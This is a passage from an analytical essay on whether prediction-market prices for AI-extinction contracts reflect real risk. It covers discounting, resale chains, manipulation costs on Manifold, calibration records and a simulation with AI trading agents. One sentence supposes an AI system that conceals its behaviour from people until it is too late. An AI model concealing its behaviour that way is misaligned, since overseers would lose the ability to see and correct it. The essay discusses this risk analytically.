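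The follow-up contract, on a return before 2027, traded at about 2.5 cents until a side contract appeared on whether its odds would exceed 5% at a set time in February 2026. InGame reported that people then bought YES until it reached 4.7 cents. Gizmodo cited lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that traders were pushing up the odds to profit from the side bet. The wait for settlement hadn't changed, so the discount rate alone can't explain why the price nearly doubled.

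The market on Jesus's return also has the payment problem. One of Neyman's commenters said that people would probably stop using money if Jesus returned. A YES buyer who took this seriously would have paid nothing, yet YES stayed at around 3 or 4 cents. Gebele and Matthes's data also include contracts without this problem, such as one on whether the Earth is flat. They treat the chance of YES there as negligible compared with the gap between the NO price and a dollar.

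### How prices compare with outcomes

If waiting distorts prices, contracts far from settlement should be less accurate, with unlikely events priced too high and likely ones too low. At a price of 20 cents, someone betting on the event locks up 20 cents, while someone betting against it locks up 80. Maresca traces this difference to a 2012 model by the economist Antweiler, in which the asymmetry pushes prices towards 50%.

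Page and Clemen tested the prediction on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. They had 512,612 trades from 1,787 contracts that each ran for about a month or longer. They estimated how often contracts trading near each price from 1 to 99 cents paid out. Many contracts were linked, such as those on rival candidates for the same office, so Page and Clemen sorted the contracts into 597 groups and drew ten trades at random from each to keep a few heavily traded elections from dominating the result.

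Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The gap between price and frequency was larger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. It was also larger for trades made more than 100 days before settlement, as expected from discounting.

But the cost of waiting at bank rates looks too small to explain all of this bias. The contracts ran for 205 days on average, and at 5% a year, a dollar paid after 205 days is worth only about 3 cents less than a dollar today. Page and Clemen found that a simple rule, buying above 50 cents and selling below, returned 9.55% on the later half of their contracts. The profit disappeared only for traders with a discount rate of about 25%. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders have rates that high because money in a long contract can't be used for repeated bets. The bias appeared even though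 Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000.

The theory also failed for prices near zero and one. If savings pay 5%, nobody out for profit should buy a share above 95 cents with a year or more to go. Some people did, and prices at both extremes were more accurate than the model predicted. Page and Clemen suspect that the people who still traded enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. This matters for doom contracts because they offer even less to traders who only want a profit.

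Gebele and Matthes ran a newer test on Polymarket, using contracts listed up to the end of 2025. They selected contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped those that later reversed sharply. Across 154,298 daily observations from 4,273 contracts, prices fell short of the eventual payout by an average of about 6 cents more for each extra year of waiting.

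To see how much of the growth in the shortfall came from discounting, they took the highest prices at each length of wait, assuming little doubt remained about those contracts, and converted the gap between those prices and a dollar into a yearly return. The return averaged 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined the highest prices. Adjusting prices for it removed 48%, 60% or 88% of the growth. The result held when they estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to others.

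The larger figures may be too high. If traders still doubted the supposedly certain contracts, part of the apparent discount is uncertainty, and the method overstates the cost of waiting. For waits of more than 180 days, the adjustment reduced a broader measure of the gap between prices and actual frequencies by only 20%. Near-certain shares stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi, which pays interest, as one would expect if discounting lowers prices, though the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

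Maresca avoided the problem of unknown probabilities by simulating a market. Ten AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each received $10,000 and a noisy clue about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They could trade on the event, then put their remaining cash into a safe asset at 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Bets settled in either four days or two years, and the exchange did or didn't pay interest. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

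Without interest, the average pricing error rose from 2.0 percentage points with a four-day wait to 2.8 with a two-year wait. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed 83% of the increase in error. The wait had a much larger effect on participation. The agents held 75% of their wealth in the market with the four-day wait, 17% with the two-year wait, and 62% with the two-year wait and interest.

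Maresca attributes the small error to the agents having equally good information in every version, whereas distant real events are often harder to predict. Some of the bias in studies of real exchanges may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than the cost of tying up money. But AI agents told to maximise their wealth may not trade like people, and all of them had a clue worth trading on. The fall in participation may be the more useful result for doom contracts, because a price is easy to move when little money is bet on it.

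The longest contract in the Intrade data ran for 649 days, and the simulated wait was two years. The 12-cent figure for 2030 isn't far beyond that range, but the 95-cent figure for 2100 comes only from the formula, and nobody has tested it.

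## Whether a YES holder can profit by selling before the end

A YES share in an extinction contract is worth nothing to a self-interested trader who holds it until settlement, but she can sell it earlier. If she buys at 4 cents and sells at 9 after a week of frightening news, she makes 5 cents while everyone is still alive. This contradicts the claim in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that a rational bettor on such a risk makes money only if the disaster happens. If enough traders expected to sell early at a profit, the price could stay above zero even if none of them had any use for money after extinction.

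Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely an alarm is and on the share's price if none comes. Suppose a trader buys a share at 4 cents and plans to hold it for a year. She sees a 40% chance of an alarm that raises the price to 9 cents. Otherwise she expects to sell at 3 cents, because a quiet year leaves less time for a disaster. On average she gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 cents, which is worth 5.2 cents today at a discount rate of 4%. Her expected profit is therefore 1.2 cents, or about 30%.

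If a is the chance of alarm, H the price after an alarm, L the price without one and p the price today, the trade pays when

aH + (1 − a)L > p × exp(rT)

With these prices, she needs at least a 19% chance of alarm. If nobody would buy the share after a quiet year, L is zero and she needs at least 46%.

As with NO shares, her own estimate of the extinction risk cancels out of the formula if she would otherwise save the money. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can make the same trade if she expects other people to panic.

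A YES holder can lose more than the 1 cent in this example over a quiet year. If YES for 2030 is at 12 cents, sceptics who want a 4% annual return stop buying NO. A year later, the same sceptics will be willing to buy NO until YES falls to about 8 cents. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* compared holding YES to holding a financial option, which loses value as its expiry date approaches.

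Still, people have made money by reselling nearly worthless shares. According to the same post, traders could buy YES on a Democratic win in Kentucky for 0.3 cents in late October 2024 and sell it on election day for 1.5 cents, five times as much, although the post's estimate of the real chance of a win was 0.1%. The price rose because NO holders wanted cash for other election bets. A NO holder could sell a share for 98.5 cents to a YES holder, who could then redeem the pair with the exchange for a dollar, leaving 1.5 cents for the YES share. The price of a doom contract could rise for the same reason, without any news about AI.

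### Working backwards from the last day

The main reply to the resale argument comes from a debate about interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that low long-term rates were evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, meaning AI that either kills everyone or causes explosive growth. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, replied that investors who expect such AI soon cannot profit by betting on it. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

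Jakob imagines a machine that takes $1 now and later pays out $100, plus compensation for the delay. If everybody knows this, patient investors will pay about $99 for the machine today, even if the payout is far away. But if the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, its owner will by then be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. Whoever holds the machine on the final day gets almost nothing from it, so nobody should buy it the day before, and nobody should buy it earlier in the hope of selling it then.

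The same steps apply to a doom contract that settles at the start of 2030. On 31 December 2029, a YES share is about to pay nothing if people are alive, and nobody can collect if they are dead, so no one who wants only money will pay for it. A buyer on 30 December would have no one to sell to on the 31st, so she won't pay anything either. A buyer on the 29th has the same problem. Repeating this step a little over a thousand times leads back to late 2026, with the price at zero on every day.

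A trader could still buy YES at 4 cents and sell it at 9, but only to someone who expects to find another buyer, misunderstands what the share can pay, or wants it for some reason other than profit. Jakob calls buying in the expectation of finding another buyer a "Greater Fool" strategy.

Sales between YES traders also can't make them richer as a group. If humanity survives, the first trader has made 5 cents, but the person who bought her share at 9 cents and kept it has lost all 9. YES traders as a group can gain when NO holders sell at a loss to get out early, as they did in the Kentucky market.

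### What could break the chain

The argument assumes that every trader wants only money, knows that the others want only money, and can reason backward from the last day. Real traders may fail any of these conditions.

A YES holder might still hope to profit because nobody knows when the last willing buyer will leave. Each trader may think she can sell in time, and some will be right. But the contract has a printed deadline, so there is a last day even if the date of extinction is uncertain. Even without a deadline, the price couldn't rise forever to give each new owner a profit. A share that starts at 4 cents and gains 4% a year reaches a dollar after about 80 years, and nobody should pay more than a dollar for something that pays at most a dollar. If all traders understood this, none would start buying to resell, so those who hope to sell in time are betting that others will work it out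 later than they do.

Buyers who want to express an opinion break the chain more completely, because they don't need to resell. Suppose that at the end of each year there is some chance that an alarm brings in enough of these buyers to take every share on offer at 9 cents. If no alarm comes before the deadline, the shares are worthless. A trader who wants 4% a year can again work backwards from the deadline to find what a share is worth each year, but now the prices before the deadline are above zero.

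Take a 20% chance each year. With one year left, the share is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 cents at the end of the year, or 1.7 cents now. With two years left, she has a 20% chance of 9 cents after the first year and an 80% chance of still holding a share worth 1.7. That comes to 3.1 cents after discounting. The same calculation for other cases gives these values:

| Chance each year of a buyer at 9¢ | One year left | Two years left | Three years left |
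|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| 10% | 0.9¢ | 1.6¢ | 2.3¢ |
| 20% | 1.7¢ | 3.1¢ | 4.1¢ |
| 40% | 3.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 6.6¢ |

So with three years left, a YES price of about 4 cents makes sense even if the chance that expressive buyers will turn up and pay 9 cents is only 20% a year.

An automated market maker lets a YES holder sell even when no person wants to buy. It also sells her the shares in the first place, when she might otherwise have no counterparty. If YES for 2030 costs only 4 cents, a sceptic who wants 4% a year won't buy NO at 96 cents. But if nobody else trades, the holder can at best sell her shares back to the market maker for what she paid.

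Her own trades also move the price against her. Take the $100 pool from the first section, with YES at 4 cents. If she spends $5, she gets about 101 shares and pushes the price up to 6 cents. Other traders then become alarmed and push it to 9 cents, which values her shares at $9.13. But selling them takes the price back down to 5.6 cents and brings in only $7.19. She makes $2.19, compared with the $6.25 she would have made if she could have bought every share at 4 cents and sold it at 9.

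Side bets and subsidies can also attract trade, as they did with Polymarket's contract on a return of Jesus before 2027. In February 2026, a side contract on whether the main contract's odds would pass 5% stood at about 25%, according to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026). A YES share in the side contract would therefore have quadrupled in value if its holders had pushed the main price above 5 cents. They raised it from 2.5 cents to 4.7, and InGame reports that Polymarket advertised the rise on X.

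Later that month, the contract also received a subsidy of $70,000 in trading rewards, which a user had contributed by accident, and volume was surging, according to *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026). By 12 June, the price had fallen to 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026). A trader who bought at 2.5 cents and sold at the peak made 88%, while one who bought at the peak and held until June was down more than half.

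### Why AI shares are different

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, objected in the discussion under Jakob's post that people who expect powerful AI soon do profit from that belief. They had already made a lot of money from investments in Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI as other investors came to expect more from AI. Shulman argued that these expectations can keep rising even if AI eventually kills all the investors, as long as enough of them think ownership will still matter.

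Jakob agreed. His argument covered only the narrow case where transformative AI makes savings almost worthless one way or another, and he thought many investors also gave weight to futures where their savings would still be useful.

Part of Shulman's point applies to doom contracts. A trader only has to be alive when she sells, and what happens afterwards doesn't affect her profit. If AI progress makes other people more worried, she can sell to them, just as an early Nvidia investor can sell to people who have become more hopeful.

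The buyer of a share in an AI company can have a good reason to keep it. In many possible futures, the company earns profits and living shareholders receive them, and the prospect of those payments gives the share a positive value today. A YES share in an extinction market never pays a living holder, so future payouts can't justify its resale price.

Traders hoping to profit from growing expectations of AI would probably buy AI stocks instead of YES shares. They could sell a large holding without moving the price much, and they would be paid in dollars instead of mana. Shulman said that the investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were betting through AI stocks. Such traders may therefore have little effect on doom prices.

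Resale weakens one of the earlier arguments that the price would be too low. In the example of two traders who bet on extinction every year, ten safe years reduced the pessimist's $100 to $23, and she could never win back the loss. If she can sell during an alarm, she can recover some of it, but she earns that money by predicting the alarm. A trader who correctly sees a high risk of extinction, but expects everyone else to ignore it until the end, still loses her money.

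### A price on future alarm

If resale were holding up the price of a YES share, the price would therefore reflect traders' expectations of how alarmed other people will become, how much those people will pay, and how soon. The values in the table don't depend on the probability of extinction. With three years left and a 20% chance each year of finding a buyer at 9 cents, the share is worth 4.1 cents whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%, unless that risk changes the chance that people become alarmed.

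An 8% yearly chance of a buyer at 20 cents also gives a price of 4.1 cents, so an observer couldn't tell from the price alone whether traders expected a fairly likely small scare or a less likely big one.

A rising price could still be a warning, since people presumably worry more when AI systems behave worse. But the relation between alarm and danger could be weak or even reversed. Visible accidents might frighten people into making AI safer, which would raise the price and lower the risk. A system that concealed its behaviour until it was too late would raise the risk while keeping the price low.

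### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months there and three years at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In response, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) describes coverage by every major publication and television news platform. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it an online panic, set off when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction.

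This was close to the event a resale trader would be waiting for. Much of it would have been old news to someone who already traded doom contracts because, as The Ringer points out, people in the industry had issued such warnings for years. Public attention therefore probably grew much more than the evidence did, so a sharp rise in doom contract prices would have suggested that prices respond to alarm.

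Hubinger's estimate was consistent with the last available price. Manifold's contract on extinction by AI before 2100 stood at 14% in June, according to Accrue. A trader could accept a risk of slightly more than 10% within a decade and still see no reason to move that price, if she thought most of the danger would come early.

A contract with an earlier deadline might have reacted more, partly because the Irish Times misreported the figure. It described a more than 10% chance of everyone being killed by the next World Cup, in 2030, which is much sooner than Hubinger had said. A trader who wanted an accurate forecast should have ignored the mistake, but someone looking to sell YES for 2030 would have benefited if enough readers had believed it and bought.

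Some of the news might have changed an informed trader's mind. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned than junior ones. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*, he also shared a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. So even a lasting price rise wouldn't have been purely a response to publicity.

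Other forecasts remained low. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. The chance of extinction by then must be lower still. If these forecasters are right, a price that followed the public mood in September would have moved away from the real risk.

No usable record of doom prices during those weeks has turned up, so we don't know whether they moved, by how much or for how long. The June price can't show this, because it is a single reading from three months before the resignation. If the trades were in dollars that could otherwise earn 4% a year, someone who bought at 14 cents in June would have come out ahead by selling at about 14.2 cents in mid-September, not counting the cost of moving the price with her own trades.

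Daily prices from August to October would help test the alarm explanation. A jump that faded along with the news coverage would fit it, while a jump that lasted could mean either that traders had changed their minds or that people were still frightened. If prices barely moved during such a widely reported alarm, buying for resale would look like a poor strategy. But even a large jump would show only that the trade could have worked. To find out whether people buying for resale had kept the price up beforehand, one would need to know whether those who sold in September had bought earlier in order to resell.

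## The case that doom prices are noise

Resale can support a doom price only if other people trade the contract, and on many of these contracts hardly anyone does. Some critics conclude that the prices are noise, meaning that they move or stay put for reasons unrelated to the risk. The payment problem discourages buying YES and the long wait discourages buying NO, which is why Scrooge McDuck thinks doom prices "aren't very informative". If both sides stay away, the price depends mostly on the market maker's opening price and what the last few visitors happened to buy.

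### Prices and trading on Manifold

The two best-known doom contracts on Manifold have had plenty of visitors. Accrue's *Manifold Markets* ranks the one on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 fourteenth by volume among 185,260 contracts, with 1,105 traders by June 2026. The contracts on smaller AI disasters are much quieter. They include Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, which offers a choice of dates, Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040?*, and Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*

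| Event | Date of price | YES price | Traders | Volume (mana) | Liquidity (mana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% | 1,105 | 7.3 million | unknown |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million | unknown |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | March 2025 | 5% | 7 | 605 | unknown |
| Rogue AI kills 1 million, by 2030 | February 2026 | 3% | 8 | 338 | about 1,000 |
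| Same contract, by 2040 | February 2026 | 15% | 8 | 338 | about 1,000 |
| Rogue AI kills 1 million before 2040, separate contract | April 2025 | 10% | 3 | 200 | unknown |
| AI disaster kills 10 million before 2040 | April 2025 | 18% | 9 | 262 | unknown |

Accrue puts a dollar sign in front of its volumes, but they are in mana. Volume is the total of all trades since the contract opened. Liquidity is the amount in the market maker's pool, and it determines how far a single bet moves the price. A contract can have a large volume and a small pool, so we can't tell from the millions in the first two rows how easy those prices are to move.

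The rogue-AI contract with a choice of dates fits the noise view best. Nobody bet on it between June 2025 and February 2026, so its prices, its number of traders (eight) and its volume (338 mana) stayed the same. With eight months less for the event to happen, the price for 2030 should have fallen a little, unless traders had become more worried.

### Do the prices agree with one another?

Whatever the true risk is, extinction by a later date can't be less likely than extinction by an earlier one, and the two extinction prices are consistent with this. But they imply an odd pattern of risk. A 5% chance between June 2026 and 2030 is about 1.4% a year. If humanity survives until 2030, the price for 2100 implies a risk of (14 − 5) / 95, or 9.5%, over the following 70 years, which is about 0.14% a year. Anyone who accepts both prices has to believe that the average yearly risk drops by nine tenths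 after 2030. This isn't a contradiction, since some people do expect most of the danger to come early, but few of them would expect such an abrupt drop.

An AI disaster that kills at least a million people can't be more likely than one that kills at least 100. In April 2025, Manifold had eight contracts on the death toll of an AI disaster before 2040, and the price fell with each higher threshold, from 78% for at least 100 deaths to 25% for a million and 7% for a billion. This consistency counts in the traders' favour, but the eight prices appear together on the page, so anyone could have spotted one out of order.

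The extinction contract's price is harder to reconcile with that of the contract on rogue AI. Extinction by 2030 stood at 5% and a million deaths at 3%, even though killing everyone would include killing a million people. The terms could explain part of the gap. The rogue-AI contract excludes deaths that result from human decisions, and incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them. That might exclude many cases, since staff at the leading companies have publicly warned of the danger. Even so, for the prices to be consistent, at least two of the five percentage points would have to come from extinctions that the rogue-AI contract doesn't count, and more than two if a rogue AI could kill a million people without killing everyone.

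The contract on AI killing more than 5% of humans, about 400 million people, also stood at 5%. Taken literally, the two prices leave no chance that AI kills hundreds of millions of people but not everyone, although the prices are 15 months apart. In the discussion below the contract, Yudkowsky said he thought AI would kill everyone in most such cases, and described the contract as covering the narrower possibility that half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle. A trader who thinks like him is pricing only the outcomes in which somebody gets paid, so her price can't be compared directly with an estimate of extinction.

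Two contracts with the same terms should have the same price. But two contracts on whether rogue AI will kill a million people before 2040 had different prices. The yes-or-no version gave 10%, while the version with a choice of dates gave 15% when its answers for 2030, 2035 and 2040 were added up. In principle, a trader could buy YES for 10 cents on the cheaper contract and NO for 85 cents on the other, paying 95 cents for a certain dollar. But if no disaster happened, she would wait more than 14 years to gain 5 cents, a return of about a third of a percent a year, and her own bets would close much of the gap before she could make a worthwhile profit.

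A stranger case is Manifold's set of contracts on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, given various other events. For any event A, the overall chance of the disaster D must satisfy

P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(D | not A)

so it has to lie between the two conditional prices. Manifold shows 13% if deep-learning revenue doubles every two years up to 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is between 5% and 13%. It also shows 45% if an AI system is shut down before 2050 for seeking power and 13% if none is, which puts the overall chance between 13% and 45%. The only figure that fits both is 13%. But then revenue must be certain to keep doubling, and a shutdown must be impossible. Rounding leaves a little room, but nobody who set these prices deliberately would want to defend that combination. Two people had traded, with a volume of 230 mana.

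Each of these failures involves at least one thinly traded contract. The mismatch from the first section, where extinction from any cause traded below extinction by AI, may be more serious. The user who noticed it linked to an AI contract by Martin Randall, whom Accrue names as the author of the heavily traded 2030 contract. The deadlines therefore probably match, which would mean that more than a thousand traders have not kept the site's main doom contract consistent with the one on extinction from any cause.

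Forecasts outside markets can be incoherent in the same way. In the same discussion, a Manifold user multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by early 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad outcome, 75% that an AI catastrophe big enough to kill a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%, and 40% that extinction follows. The result was a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade alone, and the user thought the real figure should be higher because the steps are correlated. Yet when Metaculus forecasters answered jzima's (2017) question, *Human extinction by 2100*, they gave 1.4% for extinction from any cause by that year, and their forecast had fallen to 1% by October 2025. Metaculus forecasters have no stake to lock up, so some of the incoherence in doom prices may come from how people think about extinction rather than from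 how they trade.

### What it costs to move a price

Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the site's market maker as a modified version of Uniswap, a program for trading cryptocurrencies. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the market maker keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two kinds of share constant, and the weights depend on the opening probability. When a contract opens at 50%, the weights are equal, which gives the constant-product rule from the first section.

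Suppose the sponsor put in L mana, so that the YES shares in the pool, y, times the NO shares, n, always equal L². The price of YES is p = n / (y + n), which means that n / y = p / (1 − p). Putting the two together gives

n = L × √(p / (1 − p))

A trader who spends m mana on YES adds m NO shares to the pool and takes only YES shares out. So n rises by exactly m, and moving the price from p₀ up to p₁ costs

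m = L × (√(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − √(p₀ / (1 − p₀)))

Moving the price from 5% to 10% costs about 10.4% of L, the difference between the two square roots, 0.333 and 0.229. With 1,000 mana in the pool, anyone can double the price of doom in this way for 104 mana. That is $1.04 at Manifold's early 2024 sale rate of 100 mana to the dollar.

A sceptic who wants to push the price back down has to stake 1,359 mana on NO, 13 times what the first trader spent. Buying NO adds to the YES side of the pool, and the stake comes from the same formula with the odds inverted. If humanity survives, he gets back 1,463 mana, and his profit is the 104 mana that the YES buyer lost. That is a return of 7.6% over more than three years, or less than 2.5% a year, so a sceptic who could earn 4% elsewhere would leave the price alone.

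With 100,000 mana in the pool, doubling the price costs about $104, and returning it to its original level costs about $1,359. The $104 is a small obstacle, but a jump on a contract with a thousand followers would attract attention, and existing YES holders could respond by selling.

The formula lets us reconstruct what happened to one of Kendiukhov's contracts, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*. When Kendiukhov created it, he warned that its probabilities were meaningless because it was empty. OpenAI rose from 24% on 19 April 2026 to 48% by 9 May, behind only Anthropic at 55%. Over the same period, the number of traders went from eight to nine and the volume rose by 50 mana.

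The pool held 325 mana, or 25 for each of the 13 answers. If each answer opened at 50% with its own 25 mana, moving OpenAI from 24% to 48% takes about 10 mana. NVIDIA, Amazon and "a decentralized/open-source collaborative effort" had also each fallen from 28% to 20%, and Microsoft from 20% to 15%. Each of those four moves takes about 10 mana too. So it looks as though one newcomer doubled the apparent chance that OpenAI would be to blame for the end of the world while placing five bets of 10 mana each, which total 50 mana, or about 50 cents.

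The 13 prices on 9 May added up to 365%. The title allows for more than one organisation, and some of the answers overlap, so the total could reasonably exceed 100%. But the terms award the contract to the organisation "most causally responsible", and it seems unlikely that three or four would usually qualify.

### An experiment with random trades

A cheap push matters less if other traders quickly undo it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether they do in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by placing random bets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 contracts to three groups. In the first, they bought YES until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought NO until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Because the assignment was random, any lasting gap between the groups had to come from their trades and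 not from news.

The gap between the YES and NO groups started at 10 points and fell to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of a meaningless price change was still there after two months, and most of the correction came in the first week.

Their model suggests that the price only partly recovers from a push because traders have limited money and dislike risk. After a push from 50% to 55%, traders who believe the probability is lower buy more NO, and those who believe it is higher hold less YES, but not by enough to reverse the whole push. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely differing opinions, the price recovered only about 40% of the push, even though none of the traders changed their minds. It recovers less if traders also treat the price as information and adjust their beliefs towards it. It recovers more when traders agree, since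 everyone then pushes it back towards the same figure. There is little such agreement on doom contracts, as well-informed people's estimates run from below 1% to far above 30%.

Prices recovered more on busier contracts. After a week, prices had reversed 33% of the shift on contracts with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% on the rest. For total volume, the figures were 31% and 19%. The remaining gap was 4.9 points on contracts with more trade in the previous 24 hours and 8.1 on quieter ones. Prices reversed 47% of the shift on contracts whose question also appeared on Metaculus, against 23% on the others, presumably because traders could compare the price with another estimate. These differences were all in the same direction, but only the one for recent trade was statistically significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi note that they didn't assign these characteristics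 at random. Even the quarter of contracts with the most traders, 56 on average, kept 63% of the shift after a week.

The effect persisted when real money was at stake. From December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 Manifold contracts in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, with pushes of 4 points that cost $15.72 on average. Other traders again bet against these pushes, but throughout the six or seven days of the test, the contracts on which the pair had bet YES had a higher average price than those on which they had bet NO.

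Applying this to doom contracts takes some care, because the main experiment excluded them on two grounds. It left out contracts that would settle after 2025, and Rasooly and Rozzi remark that very long ones, such as those for 2030, may be relatively easy to manipulate. It also left out any contract that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by 5 points in either direction. This removed most contracts priced near zero, since no amount of money can push a price from 5% to 0%.

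Size also matters, both for the small contracts in the table above and for the much larger doom contract for 2030. Every contract in the main experiment had at least ten traders, more than any of those small contracts. The largest had 300 traders, and the highest volume was 56,485 mana. The 2030 contract has more than three times as many traders and about 130 times the volume, so if the pattern continues, it should be harder to shift than any contract Rasooly and Rozzi tested. But its volume built up over several years, which makes it a poor guide to how many people would respond this week, and recent trade was the better predictor.

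An older experiment suggests that the wait for settlement matters too. Camerer (1998) placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and according to Rasooly and Rozzi, the bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Unlike doom traders, racing bettors learn who was right the same afternoon, and races repeat often enough for them to agree on roughly what the odds should be.

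### Manifold's record on settled contracts

Defenders of Manifold can point to a good record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and in November 2023 Manifold's contracts came close to that standard across the whole range of prices. In December 2025 Manifold reported a Brier score of 0.174. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to Manifold, calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, and the two main doom contracts have long had more than that.

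This is compatible with the experiment. If half the contracts priced at 40% should be at 37% and the other half at 43%, about 40% of them will still settle YES and the calibration chart will look perfect. These 3-point errors cancel out in the average, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 5%.

Outside reviews of Manifold's accuracy are less favorable. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports a Brier score of 0.168 for Manifold against 0.111 for Metaculus, and finds that Manifold tends to overprice YES. The two sites' scores cover different questions, so part of the gap could come from Metaculus having easier ones. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* measures the overpricing at about 8 percentage points early in a contract's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near settlement. It also finds that the contracts with the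 largest volume were no more accurate than the rest, and were less accurate in their earlier stages. The 8 points are an average over all prices, so they can't be subtracted from a doom price of 5%. But the decline in overpricing suggests that Manifold's good overall record depends heavily on prices close to settlement, and the contract for 2100 won't be close to settlement for decades.

The bigger problem is that the record consists of questions that could pay both sides. People who thought an election contract was underpriced could buy YES and be rewarded if they were right. Rasooly and Rozzi report that, at the time of the experiment, Manifold's traders could turn mana into charitable donations, and the site ranked them by earnings and showed them their accuracy. The traders responded to these incentives. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth,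 the value of donations to their favourite charity fund rose more than 200-fold in the following week. A correct YES bet on extinction earns none of these rewards, so good calibration on other questions is weak evidence that doom prices are right.

A doom contract can also enter the record only as a NO. If humanity survives to 2030, the calibration chart will gain one contract priced at around 5% that settled NO, as 95% of contracts at that price should. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to record a YES. So any chart we can look at would be the same whether the risk had been 1% or 50%. Adding more doom contracts wouldn't help much, because a hundred contracts on extinction by 2030 would all settle on the same fact.

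## The case that doom prices are opinion polls or public signals

A doom price might still show what its traders think, even though no track record can confirm its accuracy. More than a thousand people have traded Manifold's main doom contract, though someone who only wanted to earn mana had little reason to take either side. People give two explanations for this and often confuse them. On the poll view, traders have nothing to win, so they report what they believe. On the signal view, they trade to change the number that other people see, buying YES to raise the alarm or NO to mock it, and accept a loss in exchange for publicity.

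The poll view is the more common one on forums. The commenter who called Kendiukhov's contracts "mana-weighted polls" reasoned that traders in many of them can't benefit if their shares settle YES, and found the results interesting but advised care in interpreting them. The contract on how AI will kill everyone, if it does, is perhaps the purest example, because an answer can win only if nobody is left to be paid. When Kendiukhov wrote, its leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. A trader who thought the pandemic more likely couldn't expect to profit from being right, so her bet was much like a vote.

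If traders are voting, the payment problem needn't push the price down. The price then depends on who votes and how much they stake.

### A poll that counts stakes

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use a simple rule for how people trade. A trader with belief q who faces a price p buys λ(q − p) shares, where a negative number means buying NO. The factor λ is the number of shares she buys for each percentage point of disagreement, so it rises with both her budget and her keenness. As in the earlier model of cautious betting, YES and NO purchases have to cancel out, which gives

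Σλ(q − p) = 0, so p = Σλq / Σλ

The price is again an average of beliefs, weighted by λ instead of wealth. Crane and Strumpf treat this as a benchmark because people with different budgets or attitudes to risk may not trade in such a regular way.

Suppose 100 people trade a doom contract. Forty sceptics put the risk at 1%, forty moderates put it at 5%, and twenty alarmed traders put it at 40%. The median belief is 5%. If λ is 1 for everybody, the price is

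(40 × 1 + 40 × 5 + 20 × 40) / 100 = 10.4%

At that price, the alarmed traders hold 592 YES shares, and the sceptics and moderates together hold 592 NO shares (376 and 216 respectively).

So the price is twice the median even when nobody is richer or keener than anyone else. Sceptics can't go below zero, which leaves them only a few points under the median, while alarmed traders can be far above it. Differences in stakes then move the price further:

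| Who stakes more, or stays away | Price |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same λ | 10.4% |
| Alarmed traders have three times the λ | 18.9% |
| Sceptics have three times the λ | 6.2% |
| Half the sceptics and half the moderates don't trade | 15.3% |

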